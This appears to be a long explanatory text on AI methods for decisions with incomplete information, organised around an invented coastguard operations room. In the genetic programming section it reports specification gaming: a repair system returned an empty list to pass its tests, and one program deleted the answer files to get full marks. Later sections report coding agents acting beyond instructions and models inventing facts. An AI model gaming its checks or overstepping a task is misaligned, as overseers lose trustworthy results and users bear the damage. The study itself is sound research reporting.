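An officer could easily make this mistake about a sighting of a boat in trouble, since only one alert in 20 is real. Hink and Woods describe an adjustable pie chart that helps with precision. The expert says whether he would rather bet on his proposition or on the coloured slice, and the interviewer resizes the slice until he has no preference. This gives a better number for a rule the expert has already stated, but it doesn't help uncover rules he didn't think to mention.

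### A team that gave up its expert system

In the late 1980s, engineers at ISMES, an Italian research institute, planned a traditional expert system that would lead users from monitoring data to a verdict on the safety of a dam or monument. *Epiphenomenal Intelligence from Partial Models in Safety Management* (Lazzari, 2005) is a retrospective account by a software engineer who worked on the project. Within a few years the team had changed its mind. Every dam, monument and landslide is unique, so nobody can gather statistics from many copies of it. Each is difficult and expensive to measure, and outside events affect it unpredictably. The experts' knowledge often consisted of partial models.

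In the early 1990s, the team settled for a collection of these partial models and the more modest aim of filtering out false alarms and giving managers early warning of danger. One model compares each reading with a safety threshold and with the value that theory predicts. Another applies experts' rules to groups of instruments. In some installations, the system also retrieves the most similar past episode, along with experts' comments on it. The models exchange results through a shared data store, and the system often just highlights the most cautious of their conclusions. Managers then decide what to do. By 2005, the team had installed such systems on six large dams, seven monuments and about a dozen landslides.

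The team later checked about 37,000 measurements from one arch dam. The system had classed about 200 sets of readings as normal even though they went over a threshold by accident, and safety experts agreed each time. It had also issued warnings during an unusual combination of high water and abnormal air temperatures that was outside the limits of its models. The dam was not in danger, but Lazzari regards the warnings as a proper reminder to managers that the dam was in a delicate state.

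Lazzari helped build the system he was assessing, and the dam remained safe throughout the period. The review is therefore good evidence that the system spared managers needless alarms, but it doesn't show how often the system would miss a real failure. The case is useful to designers because the team stopped using the program to reach a verdict and kept the rules for smaller jobs in which somebody could state the relevant facts.

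Rule-based programs have also survived in ordinary business software, where many companies use them to apply their own policies. This works because a company that writes the policy can decide in advance which facts matter. Language models have made it possible to describe a case in free text, but an expert system can use a sentence about a cabin heater only if one of its rules mentions heaters.

### Neural networks need examples like the cases to come

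A neural network learns from past cases, so nobody has to write rules for it. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. During training, the computer feeds in past cases with known answers, compares the network's output with each answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The developers then test the network on cases they held back from training.

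If the held-back cases come from the same source as the training cases, the network's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error on future cases from that source. The estimate is no longer reliable under distribution shift, when new cases come from a different source. Suppose a new model of beacon accounts for 1% of the coastguard's alerts, or ten a month. If one in 20 of those is real, there are about six real emergencies a year. A network that caught all six in its first year could still be missing nearly 40% of such emergencies, because a network with that miss rate would have about a one-in-20 chance of catching six in a row.

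The examples also need correct answers, which the coastguard seldom has for the alerts it closed. If the designer labels every closed alert "false", the network learns to repeat the officers' mistakes, and the test counts them as correct.

A network can be wrong about an unfamiliar case and still report high confidence. Many networks turn a total score s into a probability with the formula

1 / (1 + e^−s).

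A very simple network might score a beacon by how fast it is drifting. At two knots the score is 2 and the reported chance of an emergency is 88%. A new beacon with a faulty receiver reports four knots, faster than anything in the training data. The score doubles to 4 and the reported chance rises to 98%. The training data cover this case less well than any other, but the formula doesn't account for that. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune demonstrated the problem in image-recognition networks, which labeled images with high confidence even though people could not recognize anything in them.

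In shortcut learning, a network relies on a clue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis very well, but it would be missing when the network was used on patients no doctor had yet examined. A coastguard program could go wrong in the same way if its training data recorded how many phone calls the officer made. Officers ring more often when they are already worried, so the number of calls would be an excellent predictor in the training data, but it is always zero when an alert first arrives.

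A designer who finds such a clue can remove it. Underspecification is harder to detect, because it arises when many networks fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and nothing in the procedure selects the one that will cope with new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and more than ten points apart on the pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs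 did little to predict its accuracy on the altered images, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a less artificial test than pixelated holiday photos. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies whose predicted probabilities were almost equally reliable on the four familiar cameras differed markedly in reliability on the new one. A clinic that bought one of these two would have had to test it on its own camera to find out which it had.

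These results date from 2020, when a larger classifier already did better. Its developers had first trained it on some 300 million other images, and it averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, with its copies varying by only 0.8 points. On low-contrast photographs it averaged 46.2%, against 9.1% for the smaller network, but its copies varied by 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network's. More data and larger models have greatly improved average accuracy, but it is still not safe to assume that two networks with the same test score will behave alike.

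D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, and the coastguard could run three kinds. It could compare the network's accuracy across groups, such as beacon models or types of boat. It could leave all the data from one station or one winter out of training, then test the network on that data. And it could change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the boat's name, and see whether the alert's score changes. Each test checks for a weakness somebody has thought of, so stress tests reduce the problem of unforeseen cases but don't remove it.

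### Genetic programming needs a score for every candidate

In genetic programming, the computer generates a population of small programs at random, scores them, and makes new programs by copying, changing and recombining the better ones. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five things a person must specify first: the inputs and constants the programs may use, the operations they may perform, the measure of fitness, the settings for the run, and the rule for ending it and choosing a winner. The fitness measure is the difficult one, because it has to give a sensible score to any program the search might produce.

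Here is one generation of an invented run with four programs. A real run would typically have thousands. Each program is a condition for launching the lifeboat, and its fitness is the number of correct decisions it makes on 1,000 past alerts, 50 of which were real.

| Launch if | Real emergencies caught | Launches to false alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| the berth is empty and the wind is above force 6 | 18 | 40 | 928 |
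| the beacon is moving | 40 | 150 | 840 |
| the wind is above force 6 | 20 | 190 | 780 |
| the owner answers the phone | 5 | 570 | 385 |

The computer now chooses parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. It copies the top program unchanged. Crossover then swaps parts between two parents, replacing "the wind is above force 6" in the top program with "the beacon is moving". This produces two new programs, "the berth is empty and the beacon is moving", and "the wind is above force 6" on its own. Finally, mutation makes a random change to the third program, which becomes "the wind is above force 12".

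The computer scores the new generation. The program that combines an empty berth with a moving beacon catches 38 real emergencies and makes 30 wasted launches, so 958 of its decisions are correct. The method is supposed to work this way, by combining useful parts of two mediocre programs into a better one. But the mutated program never launches, because force 12 is the top of the wind scale. It misses all 50 real emergencies and still makes 950 correct decisions, more than any program in the first generation.

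A designer could fix the score with a penalty of 20 points for each missed emergency and one point for each wasted launch. The program that never launches would then get 1,000 penalty points and the best program 270. But someone would have to justify the 20, and the station has never decided how to weigh missed emergencies against wasted launches. Genetic programming can't start until someone decides, and a designer who just picks a number makes that decision for everyone.

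Researchers have often written scores that rewarded the wrong thing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects such cases from the people involved. In one, researchers gave a sorting program that sometimes failed to GenProg, a system that evolves software repairs and scores them by the number of tests they pass. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring routine then gave full marks to it and every other candidate.

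In these cases, the researchers corrected the score or banned the behaviour, and the search eventually produced working repairs. They could do so because an empty list is obviously not a sorted one. In a subtler case, it took an expert to see the fault. A team was trying to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate by a standard criterion from geology. The best candidates scored very well, but a specialist rejected them as chaotic piles of rock that nobody with any experience of such data would accept. The criterion had left out something so obvious to geologists that none of them had written it down. Lehman and colleagues' collection shows that competent people can write a faulty score and discover the fault only when they look at the best-scoring candidates. It can't show how often this happens, because the stories were chosen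 from 90 submissions for being striking.

If nobody can write a formula for the score, a person can judge the candidates directly, which researchers call interactive evolution. The computer shows the candidates, the person rates them or picks favourites, and the computer breeds the next generation from the ones they prefer. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) surveys about 250 papers on the method, with subjects ranging from computer graphics to fitting hearing aids. The method suits hearing aids well because only the wearer knows how one sounds, and she can judge a setting in seconds. Small inconsistencies in people's ratings do little harm, partly because any result that the person can't tell from the best one is good enough.

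But people get tired, and Takagi put the practical limit at 10 or 20 generations, with small populations. Twenty candidates over 20 generations already require 400 judgements, which a scoring program could make in a moment. The limit would be tighter for launch rules, because an officer can't judge a rule at a glance as she could a picture. If she had to see what each of 20 rules did with 50 past alerts, she would review 1,000 decisions in every generation.

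To save effort, *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (Suga, Ogata and Sugano, 2008) had users rate only a few representative candidates while the computer estimated scores for the rest. It also found that users' preferences changed easily during the interaction. This may be a good sign in an ill-defined situation, because people often work out what they want by looking at examples. But it also means early estimates may reflect a goal the user has since abandoned.

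### Open-world challenges

Expert systems, neural networks and genetic programming all work best where the possible events stay the same. Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023), in *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, compare AI systems of the time to a home insurer with long records of the known risks of fire and flood. In an open world, new risks and new ways of guarding against them keep appearing. They propose four challenges for machines in such a world, two in perception and two in cognition.

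The perception challenges concern self-driving cars. In the object bias challenge, developers collect objects that cars have mislabelled on the road and use a generative model to produce many variants, such as faded stop signs, for the next round of tests. The rare scenes challenge uses familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements. For example, a car behind a lorry carrying traffic lights may identify every object correctly and still brake on a motorway. Better object recognition would not prevent this, because the car has to infer from the whole scene that these lights don't control the traffic.

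For the cognition challenges, Amos-Binks and colleagues chose *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, a video game with more than 600 kinds of monster, permanent death and a new computer-generated dungeon each game. Long-term strategy includes choosing which skills to develop and which region to enter next, and a bad choice may not cause trouble until hours later. Short-term tactics include deciding whether to fight, hide or use up a life-saving item. A player may meet a given situation only once, so they recommend guarding against the very worst outcomes even when no single outcome is predictable. Klein gives analysts similar advice.

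The paper reports no results from machines that attempted the challenges, and its description of the game as unsolved dates from 2023. According to the paper, it is impractical either to write down all the knowledge an open world demands or to learn a complete model of it. The paper suggests combining rules with learning, much as the Italian engineers had combined partial models. The game also has a fixed goal, which is to fetch an orb and survive, whereas people in an ill-defined situation may still disagree about what counts as winning. A machine that won would have shown that it can handle surprises and missing information, but not that it can handle this kind of disagreement.

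### A checklist for each subtask

A designer should ask these questions about each subtask separately, because a method that can't do a whole job can often do part of it. A single "no" is a reason to narrow the subtask, choose another method or leave the work to a person.

For an expert system:

- Can experts list every kind of fact that might change the answer, and will the list still be complete in a year?
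- Would two experts who had the same facts reach the same conclusion?
- If the rules use numbers, do the experts agree on what the numbers mean, and has someone checked for clues that share a cause?
- Does the program stop and alert someone when a case falls outside its list?

For a neural network:

- Are there enough past cases with known outcomes, including cases in which nobody took action?
- Will new cases come from the same equipment, places and ways of recording as the old ones?
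- Was every input available at the moment of decision, before any expert had reacted to the case?
- Do copies trained with different random seeds agree on a group of cases held back from training?

For genetic programming:

- Can somebody write a score that ranks every possible candidate, including one that does nothing?
- Have the people who will bear the consequences agreed to the trade-offs in that score?
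- Can the computer try thousands of candidates without harming anyone, and will an expert inspect the winner?
- If a person will do the scoring, can she judge a candidate in seconds, and are a few hundred judgements enough?

Applied to the invented coastguard room, the checklist gives different answers for different parts of the job.

| Subtask | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a beacon's registration is complete | Expert system | The coastguard wrote the registration form, so the list of facts is closed. |
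| Scoring alerts from common beacon models | Neural network, once the station follows up a sample of closed alerts | There are many similar cases, but outcomes are missing for most of the closed ones. |
| Scoring alerts from a beacon that came out last month | None yet | There are almost no examples. |
| Choosing where to station lifeboats so as to shorten the average journey to past emergencies | Genetic programming | A computer can score any arrangement, if the managers agree that the average journey is what matters. |
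| Choosing between two alerts with one lifeboat in a rough sea | None | Nobody has settled the goal or listed the options. |

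## Testing a language model on cases with missing or conflicting information

A language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it receives, can start work without the list of facts, the past cases or the score that older methods need. If an officer types that a heater has filled a moored boat's cabin with gas, a current model will very probably recognize the danger, even though nobody wrote a rule about heaters. To that extent, the older view of machines is out of date. But a model that has only half the facts still tends to answer as though it had them all, and how often it does so depends heavily on its instructions.

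A designer should test separately whether a model can list plausible explanations, notice that a fact is missing, ask the most useful question, revise when evidence conflicts, and decline to answer, because a model can be good at one of these and poor at another. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, law and software.

### Listing plausible explanations

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The coastguard officer makes a similar list when she considers both a loose beacon and a sinking boat. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standardized cases. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis and better at final diagnosis and patient management. One likely reason is that a differential has to cover the conditions that the evidence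 has not yet ruled out, while a final diagnosis is made when most of the evidence is in.

AI systems can do very well at naming the single most likely diagnosis. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares a clinical system called Doctorina with eight physicians on primary-care cases. Doctorina's first choice matched the reference diagnosis more often than each physician's, by 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Each comparison covers only about 30 cases, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. This skill would not help much in the operations room, where the officer needs to keep considering less likely explanations.

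### Noticing that a fact is missing

For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado, using the state's training materials for officials who decide claims. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for the decision, so the right answer was "inconclusive". All four systems they tested could consult the relevant law and official guidance.

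When the facts were complete, the systems answered 84–90% of questions correctly. When facts were missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM identified the gap only 8% of the time, Gemini 3 15% and GPT 5.2 30%. Larger gaps were easier to detect. GPT 5.2 deferred on 70% of cases with four missing facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred on only 7% of cases with one. Sonnet 4.5 also refused benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact, in effect treating missing information as evidence against the claimant.

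Afane and colleagues then told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones, because it now answered "inconclusive" in some cases it could have decided. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both types of case but still got more than half of the incomplete ones wrong.

A more structured method did better. The first step extracts a checklist of requirements from the guidance, the second marks each requirement as met or unaddressed, and the third reviews those marks and decides whether any gap matters. With Sonnet 4.5, this method scored 89% on both kinds of case. When the researchers merged the last two steps, the score on incomplete cases dropped to 70%. The same team designed the method and wrote the questions, so an independent test might produce a lower score. The method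 also requires official guidance. A station could write this for common alerts, but in an ill-defined situation nobody knows what belongs on the checklist, the same problem that expert systems could not overcome.

Some gaps are much easier to handle. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of small models, uses questions that the supplied reference material answers only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero without making it withhold answers it could have given. Haiku only had to compare a question with the supplied text, while the benefits cases required a model to work out which facts the law made necessary. An officer's instruction to "use only the log" may therefore stop a model from inventing a radio call but not help it recognize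 that a radio call would settle the matter.

### Asking the most useful question

*QuestBench* (2025) tests whether a model can choose the question that would supply a problem's missing piece of information. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in over 91% of simple maths problems, but in only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

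In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork into tasks with incomplete instructions. An agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, questions a second model playing the client, then builds the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software meets every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the highest score among nine models, and Claude Opus 5 passed 63%. Li and colleagues also measured how much asking questions helped two weaker models.

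| Model | Could not ask | Could ask | Received all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions made up for more than half of the loss caused by missing information. But the agents had instructions to clarify important details, and the simulated client had all the answers. GPT-6 Astra also helped to build the tasks, which may have favoured it. The agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers, too. When the researchers later asked about initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents gave wrong answers for 3–6% of them, depending on the model.

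Agents behave differently when nobody prompts them to ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 69 routine operations on computer systems, such as deleting an old branch of a project. They worded each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, the target and the possible damage, while the correct action stayed the same. In 56–68% of the runs in which agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. Vague targets such as "the old one" caused most of the wrong-target errors. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system hardly discouraged the agents from acting. A coastguard officer, by contrast, should need firmer grounds to close an alert when more lives may be at stake.

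Each question takes time, so *ClarEval* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents, penalizes redundant ones. Most of the agents lacked a systematic way of clarifying instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. Designers need both figures, because some methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in accuracy.

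In step-by-step diagnosis, the diagnostician must also decide when to stop asking for information. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the diagnostician has to request each finding from a model that holds the patient's record, and the tests cost money. Experienced physicians correctly diagnosed 20% of these difficult cases, at an average cost of $2,963. A system the researchers built from language models balanced accuracy and cost better than either the physicians or commercial models.

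More recent work identifies stopping too soon as a common error. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave a wrong diagnosis before it had enough evidence. When researchers then showed the model the evidence up to the point that annotators considered sufficient, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 49–78% of these cases, depending on the model. In many of them, then, the model could interpret the decisive finding but had answered before receiving it.

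### Revising when evidence conflicts

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), researchers added new evidence at 4,545 points in patients' records and measured how models' estimates of the patients' risk changed. Neutral information did not change the estimates, and repeating known information left them unchanged 97% of the time, which is reassuring because it means the models were not reacting to extra text alone. But the models weighed good and bad news unevenly. Subtle signs of improvement moved the estimates slightly more than subtle signs of deterioration did, while strong signs of deterioration moved them more than strong signs of improvement.

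Giving more weight to strong bad news causes trouble if the officer is also being careful. She already allows for the harm of a missed emergency when she decides how small a probability justifies calling in the crew, so if the program has also inflated the probability, she counts the same danger twice.

Another risk is that a model sticks to its first answer when later evidence changes the correct one. *DERELAB* (2026) measures this anchoring by counting how often the model keeps its original answer in such cases. A station could run the same test with alerts that looked false at first but turned out to be real.

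Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how candidates revise a judgement when experts disagree. The candidate reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then rates how the finding changes the diagnosis's likelihood, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on how many members of an expert panel chose the same rating. Suppose ten coastguard officers consider whether a boat is sinking, and the new finding is that its berth is occupied. Six choose −2, three choose −1 and one chooses 0. A model that chooses −2 gets full credit, −1 earns three-sixths and 0 earns one-sixth. The format suits ambiguous evidence because it doesn't need a single right answer. But it also rewards agreement with any mistakes the panel members share, and officers who rarely learn what happened after alerts were closed could have several mistakes in common.

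Ambiguity can also disappear when a model summarizes the evidence. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) marked 9,184 expressions of uncertainty in 1,200 clinical documents and tested how well three models preserved them. The models often kept fewer than half of the original expressions. In a coastguard summary, "possible sighting of a hull" could become "hull sighted", and the officer reading it would not know the sighting was uncertain.

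### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no good answer because they were vague, rested on a false premise or concerned something unknown. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but often don't state this in their answers, which suggests that the weakness is partly in how they respond, not only in what they detect.

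In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still picked a wrong option in 55–81% of 500 questions from one exam set and 53–82% of 490 from another. The exam format pushes models to choose an option, so these rates may overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. In open-ended tests, the models gave inappropriate answers to 30% of 861 health questions on average, and to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke errors. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

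The most realistic test is in *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,048 patient notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first provided enough information. A third settled disagreements. Even when allowed to decline, most of the models gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the notes that the psychiatrists considered insufficient for one. Mistral 3.1 did so less often, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases with sufficient information.

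When Presacan and colleagues revealed the notes one section at a time and simply asked for a diagnosis, most models gave one too early, and these early diagnoses were less accurate. At the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in over half the cases that needed it, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. Only 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the figures for declining are less stable than the size of the collection suggests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also older than the best models in the software test. Those newer models' high scores for asking don't measure how often they would decline.

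### What winning a forecasting contest shows

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, reported that people were still ahead of AI systems. It projected that the systems would overtake its general community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning systems combine general language models with programs that organize research, and some have data that the public models can't easily access.

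The Cup measured how close each entrant's forecasts came to what happened. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a Slovenian report, lists some of the questions: whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship *Hondius*, and how much a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost.

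On a favourable reading, the result shows that machines can infer what may happen next, contrary to the old view. The entrants worked from partial evidence about an open world, and nobody could have trained them on the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute added support in July, when it found that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on a separate set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) attributes much of the AI systems' success to speed, which lets them base nearly every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. For one Cup question, an AI interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

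A sceptic can accept the scores but doubt that they apply to other decisions. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the competing companies, describes tournament wins as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. More importantly, the organizers had already chosen what to ask, including that the hantavirus outbreak mattered, that five was the right threshold and that passengers should not count.

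Framing a question takes judgement even when an AI does the forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one system on a new project to end respiratory infections. The user first had to turn the project's goal into a precise question, whether the rate of infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance within five minutes. A smaller target would presumably have produced a higher probability, but a donor would still have had to decide which target mattered.

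The officer's questions are also harder. She wants to know what will happen to the crew if she waits ten minutes, compared with launching now. These are conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI systems were worse at them than the best human forecasters.

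Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions. He sells such a system, but a station could easily test the claim. It could cut off the logs of old alerts at the moment of decision, ask the model for the five questions most worth answering, and count how often the list includes the one that turned out to matter. Until a model passes a test like this, the contest results support using it only on questions that a person has framed.

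### The deleted-fact test

A designer can't tell from published results how a model will perform on her own cases with her own instructions. She can find out by testing it on solved cases after removing or contradicting the fact that decided each one.

1. **Choose the cases.** Two experienced officers separately mark the decisive fact in each case. If they disagree, leave the case out.
2. **Write four versions.** One is complete, one lacks the decisive fact, one contradicts it, and one lacks an unimportant fact instead.
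3. **Run the model.** Use the instructions it will have in service, start a new session for each version, and repeat each several times. Let the model ask questions, and have a person answer them from the case record.
4. **Mark the replies.** Record separately whether the model notices the problem, asks about it, hedges or invents something.

The version missing an unimportant fact shows whether the model responds only to gaps that matter or to any gap. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used a similar control with 53 puzzles in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. The researchers deleted either a random example or the one whose loss would affect the most questions, and told the models not to answer where information was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up on 10 puzzles after a random deletion and 11 after a targeted one,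 so its caution had little to do with what was missing. GPT-5.4 never gave up because of a deletion.

A test also needs rules for answering the model's questions. In *DynamicDx* (2026), which tests diagnosis from video, the answer to a question about the patient's history is "unknown" unless the record documents it either way. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a stand-in for the user supplies a missing fact only if the model asks about it specifically, so a model can't succeed just by asking for any other relevant information.

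In an invented alert, a beacon from a yacht starts transmitting at 22:00. The owner doesn't answer the phone, the berth is empty and the wind is rising. Three successive positions are each further downwind. At 22:20 a ferry reaches the yacht by radio, and the yacht's skipper reports that everyone is safe aboard and that the beacon has washed off the deck. The right decision is not to launch, and the radio call is the decisive fact.

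After the designer deletes the call, the remaining facts fit either a drifting beacon or a drifting boat, and the model has to recommend what to do. The table shows four possible replies and the score for each.

| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| "This could be a loose beacon or a disabled boat. Has anyone spoken to the crew since 22:00? Call in the lifeboat's crew while you find out." | Notices and asks |
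| "A loose beacon is possible, but so is an emergency." | Hedges |
| "The beacon has come loose. Close the alert." | Invents, by treating a guess as a fact |
| "The crew have confirmed that they are safe. Close the alert." | Invents a radio call |

The first reply is the best because it also prepares for the worse explanation while the officer checks. The second is honest but gives her little help. It should earn credit only if the model drops the warning when the radio call is restored to the log, since a model that hedges about every alert is not responding to the missing call.

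For the contradicted version, the designer keeps the call but has the skipper report that both people aboard are safe, and adds a marina record showing that three people sailed. The third person may have stayed ashore at the last minute, or may be in the water with the beacon. A good reply identifies the mismatch and includes a question for the skipper about who is missing. A model that repeats the skipper's report and closes the alert relies on one source without acknowledging the other. If the person with the record replies that the third passenger got off before departure, the model should revise its advice.

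People should mark at least a sample of the replies themselves. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that models acting as judges passed 78–99% of worked solutions from which researchers had deleted a required step. The judges were fairly small models, and passing a solution is defensible when a reader can infer the missing step. But a model that overlooks omissions is poorly suited to marking a test about missing information. Presacan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify replies, but first compared its marks with those of three people on 149 examples.

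### Familiar cases and marks for guessing

A model may do well on an altered case because the original was in its training data. Given Petrov's alarm without the radar reports or the number of missiles, it could still declare the alarm false because its training data included the outcome. Majmudar and Filatova found signs of something similar. On 21 of their 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as high on a damaged version as on the original, even though it had judged the damaged version unsolvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion. The model may have remembered the published answers or inferred them from the remaining examples, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

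The safest cases are recent ones from the station's own unpublished files. If the designer has to use published accidents, she can change the names, dates and places, as long as tides and distances still make sense. She should also remove from a few cases every fact that bears on the outcome. If the model still gets those outcomes right more often than the usual proportion of false alarms would explain, it probably recognizes the cases.

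Marking can undo all this care. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model never loses by guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. With a probability p of being right, answering beats declining only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k).

The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if k is 1, but only when it is more than 95% sure if k is 19. The station has to choose k based on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and a wrong "close the alert" should carry a much larger penalty than a wrong "call in the crew".

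The mix of cases can also inflate the score of a program that responds the same way to every case. In the Colorado test, a program that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored 56% overall, higher than any of the four systems scored with ordinary instructions. In the psychiatric test, few notes had too little information for a diagnosis, so a program that always gave one would seldom have been wrong to do so. The designer should therefore report separate scores for complete and altered cases, and no combined score.

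She also needs enough cases, for the same reason that six correct results prove little about a network scoring a new model of beacon. A language model that invents nothing in 50 altered alerts could still invent something in nearly 6% of such alerts. Repeating an alert doesn't add to the 50, because it only shows how consistent the model is on that alert.

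## Dividing the work between people and machine

Testing a program on altered cases shows a designer what it can do, but not which jobs it should have. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which parts of a task people do, which the machine does, and which they share. In *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, Kaliardos and Hansman (1999) found no single accepted way to do this. There still isn't one, but designers can draw on several methods that have built on one another since 1951.

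### Lists and levels

The first method came from air traffic control. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council that compared people with the machines of the day in eleven respects. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognizing patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from examples, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning by deduction, and doing many things at once. A designer who follows Fitts's list literally splits a job into functions and gives each to whichever side does it better.

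The entry on memory is out of date, since no officer remembers past alerts as well as a database does. According to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), Fitts and his co-authors had already warned in their report that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. They also urged caution about assuming that a person could take over when a complex machine broke down. By 1962, Fitts thought he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list". Designers kept using the list, and a 1997 review found that practitioners relied on it or its variants more than on any other technique.

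Kaliardos and Hansman describe two other strategies. In leftover allocation, the machine does everything it can and people do the rest. In economic allocation, the designer picks the division that scores highest on some measure, such as profit or reliability. They give three reasons why these strategies and Fitts-style lists rarely work in practice. Designers can seldom define the best result for the whole system, and often include people because no such definition exists. Nobody can model an operator's thinking well enough to predict how a given division will affect her. And the best choice for each part may be bad for the whole system. For example, a program may sort alerts faster than the coastguard officer, but if she stops reading them, she won't know which boats are at sea when a real emergency comes in.

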